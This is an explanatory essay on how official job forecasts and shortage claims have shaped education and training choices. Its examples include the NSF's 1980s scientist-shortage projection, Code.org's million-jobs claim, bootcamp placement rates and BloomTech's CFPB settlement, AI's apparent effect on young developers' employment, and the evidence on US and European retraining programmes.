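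Mervis (1991), in *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage*, describes the calculation. The number of Americans of college age had peaked in the early 1980s and would fall through most of the 1990s. Peter House, who led the work, assumed that the same share of them would earn science and engineering degrees as before, about 4 to 5 percent. As a stand-in for future demand, he used the number of degrees awarded in 1984–86, which was a record:

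shortfall = Σ (annual degrees in 1984–86 − people of graduating age × constant share)

Suppose 4 million people reach graduating age in the record year and 5 percent of them, or 200,000, earn such a degree. If only 3.4 million reach that age in a later year, the same share gives 170,000 degrees, a shortfall of 30,000. Over twenty such years, the shortfall would total 600,000.

The calculation shows how many fewer degrees universities would award than if the record years had continued. Wells explained that the NSF used "shortfall" in roughly this sense, but most readers would take it to mean unfilled jobs. The calculation doesn't estimate how many scientists employers would want to hire, and it leaves out people already in work. According to a draft paper written within the NSF in 1985, new graduates amounted to less than 8 percent of employed scientists and engineers in 1982, and unknown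 numbers of trained people moved in and out of scientific jobs every year. In *Supplement to Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s*, Marr transcribed this paper and other documents from the record of the later congressional hearing.

Another document in that record follows the number from the NSF to a local newspaper in Maryland:

| Where the figure appeared | Shortfall | Of whom | By |
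|---|---|---|---|
| NSF working drafts | 540,000, rising to 675,000 | People with a bachelor's degree in natural science or engineering | 2000 and 2006 |
| Task force set up by Congress, 1988 | Up to 560,000 | Science and engineering professionals | 2010 |
| *Chronicle of Higher Education*, 1989 | 560,000 | Scientists and engineers | 2000 |
| Women's College Coalition, 1989 | About 750,000 | Scientists and engineers | 2000 |
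| *Frederick Post*, 1990 | 750,000 | Scientists and engineers | 2000 |

The degrees had become scientists by the second step. By the third, the deadline had moved ten years closer.

There had been good reasons for caution. According to Kuehn and Salzman, economists who examined wages, employment and graduate numbers had found little evidence of earlier claimed shortages of engineers. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, had warned in December 1985 about the dangers of projecting demand for scientists, according to a later OTA paper. The NSF's own statistical staff had also criticized a 1989 draft, according to Marr's (2010) contents list for the hearing record, *Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s*, but House rejected their critiques.

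The 1987 study had almost no outside review. The NSF named nine reviewers, seven of them from outside the agency. When Wells's team contacted them, eight said they had given no formal comments and the ninth could not remember. NSF officials said that by "review" they had meant "professional interaction".

The number was still useful to the NSF, whose director, Erich Bloch, was trying to get the agency's budget doubled. A 1990 law on science education cited the shortage as a reason for more federal spending, and House and a co-author wrote in a book that the shortfall argument had helped justify the doubling. President Bush's science adviser, Allan Bromley, doubted that the shortage was so large. He also worried that able students would flock to fields with projected shortages and set off dangerous oscillations, which is the cobweb problem.

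Howard Wolpe, a Democratic congressman who chaired an oversight subcommittee, opened an inquiry in 1991 and held a hearing in April 1992. *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* (West, 1992) reports that expert witnesses said the shortage, which was supposed to begin in the late 1980s, had "never materialized", and that many fields had a surplus. House replied that the study described a hypothetical situation and that he had never meant it as a forecast. The BLS makes a similar distinction between projections and forecasts, but House's defence was much weaker because he conceded under questioning that he had boasted in his book of how widely people had accepted the study's assumptions.

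Forecasts of a shortage of people with doctorates failed at about the same time. The National Research Council attributes the failure of the NSF's models partly to unforeseen events: a recession, the end of the Cold War, and a law abolishing compulsory retirement, which kept older professors in their posts. The models also did not account for how salaries, immigration or moves between fields could close a gap between supply and demand. Many young people who had started graduate school expecting plenty of jobs were "sorely disappointed".

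It is unclear how many of them enrolled because of the forecasts. Research funding may have drawn in more students than the forecasts themselves did. House and his co-author wrote that the basic research budget had grown to speed up the production of PhDs, and research grants pay for graduate students whether or not there will be jobs for them. A forecast that leads to more research funding can therefore increase supply even if no students read it. According to the National Academies, the committee behind the workshop recommended in 2000 that the NSF stop producing or sponsoring official forecasts of supply and demand, partly because an agency that benefits from a predicted shortage has a conflict of interest.

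### What students respond to

The most direct test of whether an official outlook changes students' choices is a Dutch experiment with 28,186 pupils aged 13 to 16 in 243 pre-vocational schools (de Koning, Dur and Fouarge, 2025, *Correcting Beliefs About Job Opportunities and Wages*). The schools' existing careers program gave each pupil a shortlist of 20 suitable occupations, and the pupil picked five. Pupils at randomly chosen schools then saw the job opportunities in those five occupations, based on ROA's forecasts, and at some of these schools they also saw hourly wages. Pupils at the remaining schools saw neither.

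Most pupils had been too optimistic, especially about the occupations they liked best. The information made their beliefs more accurate and led some to change their favourite occupation. Records covering up to four years showed a small but lasting effect on what they studied. Job opportunities in the programmes they chose were up to 2.9 percent better, and hourly wages were 1.25 percent higher, or about 19 cents on a wage of €15. Most of the movement was between programmes in the same sector. Naming a researcher rather than the research centre as the source of the information made no difference.

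Earlier experiments mostly gave students the average earnings for each field of study. Some found that students moved towards better-paid fields, while others found no effect on enrolment. In one study that de Koning and colleagues review, students became more likely to enrol in a field after receiving information about it, whatever the information said. If that is common, publicity for an occupation could attract students regardless of the forecast. In the United States, Ruder and Van Noy's *Labor Market Expectations and Major Choice for Low-Income, First-Generation College Students* (2017) found that earnings figures lowered students' expectations of their own pay. According to Campus Technology's *Study* (2018), Rutgers University later published research showing that such figures did not change students' choice of major.

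The response is weak partly because pay is only one factor in the decision. *The Effect of Labor Market Information on Community College Students' Major Choice* found that fewer than 40 percent of the Californian students sampled could correctly rank broad groups of majors by how well their graduates did at work. Their choices depended mainly on which courses they expected to enjoy and get good grades in.

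Students do respond when the labour market itself changes. De Koning and colleagues cite studies showing that students choose better-paid fields when unemployment is high, and that they enter different college programmes when a local industry's demand for workers rises or falls. Together with the evidence on engineers, this suggests that students respond more to the changes they see in pay and hiring than to published outlooks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to outlooks, because the experiments tested only a few minutes of information, while a slump can be in the news for years.

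### Computer science degrees since the dot-com boom

American computer science has been through the cycle at least twice. The US Department of Education counted about 42,000 bachelor's degrees in the field in 1986 and about 25,000 in 1994. The internet boom then attracted students again. Technology shares crashed in 2000, but the number of degrees kept rising until 2004, when it reached about 59,000. Many of those graduates had enrolled just as the boom was ending. By 2009 the number had fallen by more than a third, to about 38,000.

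That fall went too far, because employment of software engineers grew by half between 2008 and 2018, while annual degrees did not regain their 2004 level until about 2015. Employers could partly fill the gap by hiring people from other fields. Data from the 1990s cited by the National Research Council show that only a third of people in computer science jobs had a degree in the subject, and more than half of people with a bachelor's degree in it worked in something else. This movement between fields makes shortages and gluts milder in computing than in a licensed profession such as medicine.

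The number of degrees roughly tripled after 2009, to more than 110,000 in 2023, while "learn to code" campaigns were also promoting the field. The number of software developers grew more slowly, not quite doubling between 2008 and 2025.

Computer science enrolment has since fallen. In autumn 2026 it fell by 12.4 percent at four-year colleges, 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and 10.4 percent in graduate programmes (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends*, 2026). *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that undergraduate programmes have lost 18 percent of their students in two years and graduate programmes 27 percent. Together, these figures imply that in autumn 2025 undergraduate enrolment fell by about 6 percent and graduate enrolment by nearly a fifth.

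Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 percent in autumn 2026, so undergraduates are not turning away from college in general. Enrolment in health majors at four-year colleges rose by 6.2 percent. The graduate figures are harder to interpret. Enrolment in master's programmes fell by 3.7 percent across all subjects, and The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) cites costs, new limits on federal loans and uncertainty about AI as causes of the year's enrolment trends. *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the number of new full-time graduate students in science, engineering and health had already dropped by about 10 percent between 2024 and 2025.

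Official projections cannot have caused the fall in undergraduate computing, because when it began, BLS still projected that employment of software developers would grow by 16 percent in ten years. Students seem to have reacted to news about AI and to the weak market for junior programmers, but survey evidence on AI's influence is ambiguous. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) asked high school students whether they had considered studying computer science and whether generative AI had changed their minds. Of those surveyed, 22.5 percent were still considering it and 27.5 percent no longer were. The researchers concluded that AI had little influence on the choice, but 27.5 percent is a large share, and the answers do not show how many would have dropped the idea anyway.

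#### Correction or new error

The fall could be called a correction, because degrees had grown much faster than jobs and BLS has since cut its projected growth for developers to 10 percent. The fall also looks moderate so far. If degrees dropped by 18 percent from their 2023 level, universities would still award about as many as in 2019.

But the fall in total enrolment probably understates the fall in new students. If a four-year course with 100 students in each year shrinks by 12.4 percent in one autumn, and nobody already on the course leaves, the new intake is only about 50. Some students already enrolled probably switched to other subjects, so the intake need not have halved, but the class of 2030 could still be far smaller than an 18 percent fall suggests.

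Halving the number of graduates would be right only if employers wanted about half as many in 2030. AI might reduce demand for beginners by that much, but nothing in the BLS projections indicates that it will. If demand stays higher than that, the students now avoiding computing will have repeated the mistake of those who avoided it after the dot-com crash.

People who enrol now while others stay away may not benefit as the earlier cycle suggests, because in the cobweb model small cohorts lead to high salaries only if demand stops falling. Suppose we start again with 100 graduates and a salary of 100, but demand drops by 20 every four years. The first drop cuts the salary to 80. The next three cohorts shrink to 84, 81 and 67 graduates, yet their salaries still fall to 76, 59 and 53.

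The fall in 2025 therefore looks like a reasonable correction. The much larger fall in 2026 is riskier, because it will be justified only if AI cuts demand for new programmers far more than BLS expects. BLS has underestimated such declines before, most notably for typists, but software employment still grew after the last time students left the field in large numbers.

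## Coding campaigns and bootcamps

Code.org, a non-profit that Hadi Partovi and his twin brother started in 2012 with backing from large technology companies, campaigned to bring computer science into every American school. Its best-known argument was that by 2020 the United States would have a million more computing jobs than computer science students to fill them. The argument drew on an official projection, but that projection did not predict a shortage.

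### The million unfilled jobs

Code.org estimated a shortage of computing workers simply by subtracting 400,000 expected graduates from 1.4 million expected computing jobs over ten years, according to Guzdial's *Closing the Computing Labor Shortage with Computing in Schools*. Guzdial also noted that some experts doubted there was a shortage of technical workers at all.

BLS projected that employment in computer and mathematical occupations would grow from 3,542,800 in 2010 to 4,321,100 in 2020, a gain of 778,300 jobs rather than 1.4 million (Lockard and Wolf, 2012, *Occupational employment projections to 2020*). The other 620,000 or so in Code.org's figure appear to be replacement openings. The 400,000 graduates equal ten years of output at 40,000 a year, roughly the number of computer science degrees universities were awarding at the time.

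Gianchandani (2012), in *Revisiting “Where the jobs are…”*, had shown new jobs and total openings separately when presenting the same projections to computing researchers. That distinction soon disappeared. The teachers' union NEA (2015) told its members that there would be "1.4 million new jobs in computer science" and attributed the whole comparison to the Department of Labor. A set of advocacy slides, *America's Untapped Opportunity*, called the gap "1,000,000 unfilled programming jobs", although the total included jobs such as office computer support. Constantinescu (2016), in *Computer Science*, reported that four years before the deadline, a Washington think tank was still using Code.org's data to predict a shortfall of one million.

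Code.org reasonably included openings left by people leaving computing, but it counted only computer science graduates as available to fill the jobs. If only about a third of new entrants had a computer science degree, the same share as among the field's workers in the 1990s, people with other backgrounds would fill about 930,000 of the 1.4 million openings, nearly the entire projected shortfall of one million. The comparison is approximate because many computer science graduates take jobs in other fields.

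Immigration was another omitted route. The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled workers, and Code.org's *Summary of source data for Code.org infographics and stats* classes 59 percent of H-1B positions in 2014, about 85,000, as computer science. The data come from the office that certifies employers' applications, so they probably include renewals and applications that never led to a visa. But even 25,000 new arrivals a year would have supplied a quarter of the missing million over the decade.

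Students also responded to the demand. Judging by the Department of Education's annual counts, universities awarded about 650,000 bachelor's degrees in computer science between 2011 and 2020, rather than the projected 400,000.

If 620,000 people had left computing over the decade and only 400,000 had entered, about 3.3 million would have remained in 2020. The BLS employer survey, which excludes the self-employed, counted about 4.6 million in May 2020 and about 5.2 million in May 2023. At least 1.7 million people must therefore have entered during the decade, more than four times the number of graduates in Code.org's sum. BLS had underestimated the number of computing jobs, and employers still filled them.

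A later version of the claim compared more than 700,000 open computing jobs with 80,000 graduates a year. Business leaders and educators used it to lobby governors, according to WorkingNation's *The case for making computer science a part of every K-12 curriculum*. This version makes a different mistake, which is to treat open jobs as evidence of a shortage of people. A developer who changes companies fills one vacancy and leaves another, so hundreds of thousands of jobs can be open at any moment without a shortage.

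### What was built on the claim

In *Testimony of Hadi Partovi*, Partovi (2014) told a congressional subcommittee that 20 million students, including a quarter of American schoolchildren, had taken part in Code.org's first Hour of Code in December 2013, the month before he testified. They spent an hour on online programming puzzles with video lectures by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. Partovi wanted Congress and the states to treat computer science as a core subject. At the time, 17 states let it count towards graduation requirements in mathematics or science, and six of those had changed their rules in 2013. Ten years later, 57.5 percent of American high schools taught it, according to Code.org.

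Partovi cited BLS projections and job advertisements, but he also argued that doctors, lawyers and bankers need to know how software works. That argument does not depend on a shortage of programmers, so the failure of the million-jobs claim is not a reason to drop computing from schools.

Programmes for adults depended much more on whether jobs were available. President Obama launched TechHire in March 2015 to connect cities and states with employers that had technology vacancies, often through bootcamps and other short courses. The Department of Labor later funded it with $150 million in grants. The coalfields of eastern Kentucky had their own TechHire scheme, and a start-up there called Bit Source became famous for retraining miners as programmers. More than 900 people applied for about ten places. Bit Source showed that some miners could learn to code, but its trainees were highly selected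 and it had no jobs for the other applicants. In England, the government began funding Skills Bootcamps in 2020. These are free courses for adults that last up to 16 weeks and end with a job interview. Many teach digital skills.

Private bootcamps served the largest market. A full-time course typically lasts 12 weeks, according to Inside Higher Ed. The company 2U ran bootcamps under the names of more than 50 universities and had over 96,000 graduates.

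### How placement rates are calculated

Bootcamps advertised their placement rates, which depend heavily on who is counted. Suppose 100 people enrol and 80 finish. The school excludes 10 graduates it considers not to be looking for work, and 14 of the other 70 do not answer its survey. Of the 56 who answer, 42 have some kind of paid work, including 28 in full-time programming jobs.

| What the school reports | Calculation | Rate |
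|---|---|---|
| Any job, among job-seeking graduates who answered | 42 ÷ 56 | 75% |
| Any job, among all graduates | 42 ÷ 80 | 53% |
| Full-time programming job, among all graduates | 28 ÷ 80 | 35% |
| Full-time programming job, among everyone who enrolled | 28 ÷ 100 | 28% |

All four rates describe the same class. The lower three are somewhat too low because they count everyone who did not answer as having no job. If those 14 graduates had done as well as the rest, 44 percent of the class would have full-time programming jobs. Graduates with good news are probably more willing to answer, so the true figure probably lies between 35 and 44 percent. Definitions of success also vary. For Skills Bootcamps, the government counts a new role or new responsibilities with the same employer as a positive outcome. That makes sense for people whose employers sent them, but it means that some positive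 outcomes are not career changes.

Even an accurate placement rate does not measure a course's effect, because some students would have found the same job without it. In *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women in Technology* (2022), Susan Athey and Emil Palikot measured the effect of two Polish programmes for women seeking technology jobs. Both had more applicants than places, so Athey and Palikot allocated the places at random. In one programme, experienced professionals mentored the women individually, and 42 percent found a technology job within four months, compared with 29 percent of the applicants who did not get a place. The other programme, which cost about $15 per participant, helped women build a portfolio of work and raised the proportion who found a technology job from 20 to 29 percent.

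The mentoring programme could have advertised a placement rate of 42 percent, although it raised the rate by 13 percentage points. These are good results, especially at $15 a person. But neither programme taught beginners to code, so the results are better evidence for help with job hunting than for bootcamps.

### The BloomTech case

BloomTech, formerly Lambda School, offered online courses of six to nine months in subjects such as web development. Students could pay nothing upfront by signing an income-share agreement, which promised the school part of their future earnings. In April 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that BloomTech and its chief executive, Austen Allred, had deceived students. The company and Allred settled without admitting or denying the findings.

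According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024), BloomTech and Allred claimed between 2017 and 2019 that 86 percent of students were hired within six months. The school later advertised rates of at least 71 percent. Its private reports to investors, which used more accurate methods, consistently showed about 50 percent, and for 2020 graduates the rate in the first half of 2021 was around 30 percent. Allred also tweeted that one cohort had achieved 100 percent placement, but later admitted in a private message that the cohort had one student.

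Under most of the agreements, graduates who earned more than $50,000 in a related job paid 17 percent of their pre-tax income for 24 months, up to a maximum of $30,000. Someone earning $60,000 would pay $850 a month, or $20,400 in total. Graduates earning about $88,000 or more would reach the cap. Those who completed their payments paid about $24,000 on average, compared with $20,000 for students who paid upfront. Anyone who missed one payment could owe the full $30,000 at once.

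BloomTech sold many of the agreements to investors soon after students signed them, typically for $7,000 to $10,000 each, even though it had told students, "We don't get paid until you do." If those were the full prices, investors needed only 29 to 42 percent of students to pay the average $24,000 to break even. The agreements were supposed to give the school a reason to find its students work, but it made far more from selling them than from graduates' payments on the ones it kept. BloomTech had also calculated internally that it could become profitable by enrolling more students and placing fewer than half of them in jobs.

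The CFPB permanently banned BloomTech from consumer lending and banned Allred from student lending for ten years. It cancelled the debts of some graduates who had not been making payments. It fined the company only $64,235 and Allred $100,000 because both had limited ability to pay.

BloomTech recruited restaurant and shop workers, and nearly half of its students in 2020 had no degree or professional qualification, while the average student on a coding course has at least a bachelor's degree. Other schools may have placed more graduates partly because their students were already more employable. But the campaigns promised people like BloomTech's students a way into software without a degree. About half of those students got a suitable job in good years, well before ChatGPT existed.

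### The contraction since 2022

2U bought the bootcamp company Trilogy for $750 million in 2019. 2U was still expanding in October 2022, when its online learning platform, edX (2022), announced a new bootcamp brand. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. 2U (2024) announced in September 2024 that it had emerged from bankruptcy, and on 4 December it said it would stop offering bootcamps.

Norden (2024) explained in *A New Chapter in Tech Training at 2U* why the company would replace its bootcamps with short certificates, starting with subjects such as Python and machine learning. The company's reasons were that employers wanted fewer beginners and could choose from more experienced people, that shorter and cheaper courses had appeared, and that generative AI had made it easier to learn the skills needed for an entry-level job. On the same day, Rutgers (2024) announced that it would restructure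 its bootcamps and give current students much more careers support after they graduated.

These reasons are plausible, but they also let 2U blame the market rather than its product or finances. Class Central's *2U Abandons Bootcamp Business, Announces More Layoffs* traces the company's troubles to its $800 million purchase of edX. Higher Ed Dive reports that some graduates thought the courses overpriced and had not realised how large a part 2U played in developing them, though 2U defended the courses' quality. 2U's exit shows that bootcamps no longer worked for the company, but not how much AI contributed to the problem.

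### Interest rates, oversupply and AI

Three things changed for new programmers at about the same time. Interest rates rose from March 2022, which made it more expensive for technology companies to expand. Universities were producing record numbers of computer science graduates, and then AI began to write code.

Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, tried to separate the effect of AI from a general slump in the industries that employ programmers. They calculated how many coders there would have been if coders had stayed the same share of each industry's workforce. Coder employment was still growing after ChatGPT's release, but its annual growth was about 3 percentage points lower than before, even after they allowed for slower growth in those industries. By early 2026, that would add up to about a tenth fewer coders than if the earlier trend had continued.

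Their result makes it unlikely that the slowdown was only a technology slump. It does not prove that AI was responsible, because employers may have cut coders' share of jobs for other reasons, such as having hired too many during the pandemic.

The evidence on beginners comes mainly from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month until June 2026. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment had fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 10 percent in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap. The decline came mostly from companies hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them.

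Software developers followed the same pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues showed in January 2026 that the number of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 20 percent since late 2022. In July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures monthly, still reported large declines for this group and growth for developers over about 35.

Oversupply cannot explain this by itself. A glut of graduates should lower pay and leave at least as many young people in programming jobs. Instead, their number fell, and for a time after ChatGPT's release, young developers' base pay rose somewhat faster than older developers'. The extra graduates explain why each opening attracts so many applicants, but employers must also have wanted fewer beginners.

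Interest rates explain the start of the decline better than its continuation. The gap for young workers grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, long after rates had peaked. It also barely changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. However, their measure of sensitivity comes mainly from industries that make goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected software companies. The pattern also persisted without technology firms or computing occupations, so a slump confined to technology cannot explain the whole gap, though it could still have hurt programmers in particular.

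The best evidence that AI reduced young people's employment is that the declines were mainly in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI, rather than those where AI mostly assists them. Interest rates would not produce that difference. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024 with the broadest set of controls, and other factors probably caused earlier declines. On that reading, AI had little to do with the bootcamps' troubles in 2023 but made a recovery less likely afterwards.

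Other researchers are less convinced. Morgan Frank and colleagues found that AI-exposed jobs had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler attribute much of the pattern to remote work, which may make companies less willing to train beginners. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result in the ADP data. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found little effect of AI on employment or wages.

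Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report results that weaken their case. When they controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations fell from 18 to 9 percentage points and was only marginally significant. That control may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at what people learn at university. More worryingly, between 2022 and 2024 the difference for young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in a large government survey, small enough to be due to chance. ADP's clients tend to be large firms, and some young programmers may have found work in small ones.

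The number of young developers at the firms ADP covers has fallen, probably partly because of AI, but the size of the national decline is uncertain. The data also group people by age rather than experience. A former miner or waiter who becomes a programmer at 38 is in an age group where the number of developers is growing, so a collapse in jobs for the people bootcamps recruited might not show up in the figures.

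### Occupation, entry level, course and timing

Code.org was right that computing would grow, and the projection it relied on turned out to be too low. But a forecast for an occupation counts beginners and experienced workers together. Suppose an occupation has 900 experienced workers and 100 beginners. If the number of experienced workers grows by 5 percent and the number of beginners falls by 20 percent, total employment rises by 2.5 percent. An accurate forecast of that growth would mislead people looking for their first job in the occupation.

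The claim that a short course was enough to enter the occupation was weaker from the start. BLS's projections of programming jobs were not evidence that employers would treat people with a few months' training like other programmers. BloomTech's placement rate of around 30 percent in early 2021 is the clearest sign of this, because technology companies were hiring heavily that year and interest rates had not yet risen.

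Most of the children who tried the Hour of Code in 2013 were too young to help fill any shortage in 2020, however accurately it was calculated. Only those who were already about 15 or older could have finished a degree by then. A child who was ten in 2013 reached graduation age in 2025, five years after the campaign's projection ended, when young developers were having far more trouble finding work.

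## Retraining programmes for workers who lost their jobs

The US government pays to retrain many workers who lose their jobs, and which courses it funds depends partly on official projections. About 500,000 people a year join the two main adult programmes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), according to *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026). About 200,000 of them get a training voucher. The vouchers cost about $2,500 each, or roughly $500 million a year, a fiftieth of what the government spends on Pell Grants, its main grants for low-income students.

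### From projection to eligible course

The Pennsylvania Department of Labor & Industry's *High Priority Occupations* (2025) explains how the state turns projections into a list of occupations for each local area. An occupation first needs enough projected openings, from 20 a year in the smallest areas to 75 in the largest, such as Philadelphia. It must also pay a local living wage, which the state caps at $43,242 a year. The state then drops occupations that seem to have a surplus of workers because they lost more than 10 percent of their jobs in two years, their average pay fell, their unemployment rate is at least 10 percent, or more than three people complete training per opening.

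None of these tests depends on whether the state expects the occupation to shrink. A related statewide list, the Center for Workforce Information & Analysis' *2024 Pennsylvania In-Demand Occupations List* (2024), includes insurance claims clerks, although the state projected that their number would fall by 5.9 percent, from 8,680 to 8,170. Replacement demand kept them on the list, with 708 openings a year.

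The test for past job losses would also miss most declines caused by technology. An occupation that loses 10 percent of its jobs every two years loses 41 percent in a decade, about as fast as programmers' jobs disappeared between 2008 and 2018. Typists' jobs fell by 28 percent in eleven years, so the occupation would have stayed on the list. The April 2025 rules measured job losses only up to 2022, which is too early to show any effect of generative AI.

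The limit on the number of trainees is also loose. The state will still pay to train more people when there are already three newly trained people for every opening, so at least two in three will not find work in the occupation. The department notes that its data on course completions are sometimes unreliable.

A local board can petition to add an occupation to the list for three years if three businesses write letters promising enough openings (more than 25 a year between them in the largest areas). These letters may contain newer information than a projection, but employers have an interest in having the public pay to train their recruits.

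The last step turns the projection into a yes-or-no decision on each course. A table matches course subjects to occupations, and a course qualifies for WIOA money only if the table links it to an occupation on the local list. Boards anywhere in Pennsylvania may then send people to it, even where the occupation is not a priority.

These lists are becoming more important. Workforce Pell, a new federal scheme, extends Pell Grants to short job-training courses. Each governor must set criteria for choosing the eligible occupations, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Education.

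### The randomised trial of federal training

*Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) evaluated the Workforce Investment Act, which WIOA replaced. The study covered 28 randomly selected areas and more than 35,000 jobseekers. A lottery gave each person access to basic job-search services alone, those services plus individual help from staff, or both plus money for training. Over 30 months, individual help raised earnings, but access to training money produced no detectable further gain.

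The courses may still have helped. The trial measured the value of offering federal funding more than the value of training, because many people without access to that funding found training elsewhere. The thirty-month follow-up was also short for anyone who spent a year or more of it in class. Fortson and colleagues add that the results might have differed in a stronger economy or with more funding.

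Jacobs and Canedy used 23 million records of participation in WIOA programmes between 2017 and 2023 to study whether people moved into work that was harder to automate. Most of the records were for help with job search, and only about 5 percent of participants received any training. Where the records were good enough to tell, 45 percent of people returned to their old industry and 27 percent to their old occupation.

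Each person also received a score from −1 to 1, based half on the change in pay and half on the change in how routine the work was. The median was 0.01, or almost no change. Apprenticeships had the best results but made up 2 percent of WIOA training in 2023–24.

The study has no comparison group, and only about 1 percent of the records that Jacobs and Canedy sampled had enough data for a score. People who found no work got no score, so overall outcomes were probably worse than the scores indicate. The study is therefore weak evidence about what training can achieve, but it suggests that the system mostly returns people to the kind of work they did before.

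### Two verdicts on Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was more generous. It offered workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition up to two years of training, with income support while they studied. It stopped approving new groups of workers in July 2022. The two main studies of the programme have conflicting findings on whether it worked.

Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, compared participants in 26 states with similar manufacturing workers who had claimed unemployment benefits at about the same time. Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education and training, while the other workers spent 6. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 less than the other workers.

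*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) followed about 300,000 workers to estimate the effect of a retraining programme. Applications were assigned to government investigators largely by chance, and some investigators approved more than others, so similar workers had different chances of approval. Those who took up the programme gave up about $10,000 in income while training but were about $50,000 ahead after ten years.

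Timing explains part of the disagreement. Many of Schochet's trainees finished their courses during the 2008–09 recession, when the comparison workers had already found jobs, and the study stopped after four years. TAA participants may also have had worse prospects to begin with. When Schochet and colleagues compared them only with people who had used up their unemployment benefits, the effect on employment became positive and the effect on earnings disappeared. Hyman's method accounts better for this possible difference, so its positive result seems more credible.

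But the yearly advantage that Hyman found had vanished by the tenth year. Hyman attributes this to skills that were in demand for only a short time. Counting the costs of training and income support, Hyman estimates a return of 0 to 9.1 percent a year.

### Training designed with employers

The best results come from sectoral programmes, which train people for a particular industry and work closely with its employers. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomised evaluations with 6,465 participants, mostly low-income people without degrees.

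The WorkAdvance evaluation tested one programme model at four organisations. Each screened its applicants, and a lottery then decided who got a place. The organisations taught job skills and workplace habits, helped participants find work, and stayed in touch with them and their employers afterwards.

| Provider | Target sector | Working in the sector, without and with the programme | Effect on annual earnings, years 2–3 |
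|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, New York | Information technology | 18% and 60% | +$4,877 (31%) |
| Towards Employment, Ohio | Health care, manufacturing | 31% and 49% | +$1,532 (12%) |
| Madison Strategies, Tulsa | Transport, manufacturing | 21% and 44% | +$870 (6%) |
| St. Nick's Alliance, New York | Pest control, environmental clean-up | 10% and 21% | −$90 (−1%) |

Only the Per Scholas gain was statistically significant by itself, but the average gain across the four, 13 percent, was significant too. Per Scholas cost about $4,500 more per person than the services the control group used, and raised earnings by almost $29,000 over five years.

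Project QUEST, in San Antonio, supports people through one to three years of community college courses for health jobs such as nursing. Its participants earned slightly less than the control group for two years, then 21 percent more in the sixth year and 15 percent more in the eleventh.

These programmes raised earnings mainly by moving people into better-paid jobs, not by getting more of them into work, so the choice of job matters. One programme, St. Nick's, doubled the share of participants working in its target sector, but that sector paid no better than the work they would otherwise have found.

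Training seems to matter, not just help with job hunting. Two of the providers at first tried to place half their participants in jobs before training them. They were disappointed with the results and switched to training first. Later participants gained more, although the difference could be due to chance.

Employers often provide too little training in skills that workers can take to a competitor, and sectoral programmes can provide that training. These programmes also choose the occupation and vouch for the trainee. People with a WIOA voucher, by contrast, must choose from more than 75,000 courses without comparable data on their results, according to research by Deming that Jacobs and Canedy cite. About 40 percent of these people train for low-paid support jobs such as nursing assistant.

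Some of the success may depend on who takes part. Applicants had to pass reading and mathematics tests, and sometimes a drug test, before entering the lottery. The comparison is fair because both groups passed this screening, but the gains may not extend to people who would have failed it. Most participants were also not experienced workers whose occupation had declined. Such workers, for example a 50-year-old bookkeeper replaced by software, may have more to lose by starting again.

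#### The role of forecasting

Long-range forecasts seem to have played little part in this success. The programmes looked for strong local demand at the time and asked employers what they needed. Per Scholas did not need a ten-year projection to move from teaching computer repair in the early 2000s to a wider range of IT skills by the 2010s. It raised earnings in both periods.

Katz and colleagues also considered whether the programmes succeeded by spotting temporary shortages before other trainers did. If so, the gains should have faded as more people trained for the same jobs. But in three of the evaluations the gains lasted at least five years, which suggests a more permanent shortage of training or of access to good jobs.

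Even a correct forecast of which jobs will grow is not enough to make retraining work. Forecasters have long expected health care to grow, and Project QUEST successfully trained people for it. But three later trials of shorter health courses found no detectable gain in earnings in follow-ups of up to three years. These courses gave participants little more training than the control groups got elsewhere, and trained them for lower-paid health jobs.

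### Shortage lists in Europe and the UK's National Retraining Scheme

Leduc and Tojerow (2025), in *Closing the Mismatch*, tested whether information, which is cheap to provide, would help jobseekers move into shortage occupations. Working with a public employment service, they told some of 100,000 recently unemployed people about these occupations and the courses that led to them. Participation in courses on general skills rose by 6 percent, but enrolment in training for the shortage occupations did not rise. Those who received the information searched more for jobs in high demand but were no more likely to find work.

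More training does not guarantee more employment. Lehner and Schwarz (*What Prevents Job Seekers from Training?*, 2026) found in a trial with 11,000 Austrian jobseekers that information raised training enrolment and completion by 18 to 27 percent but had no overall effect on employment.

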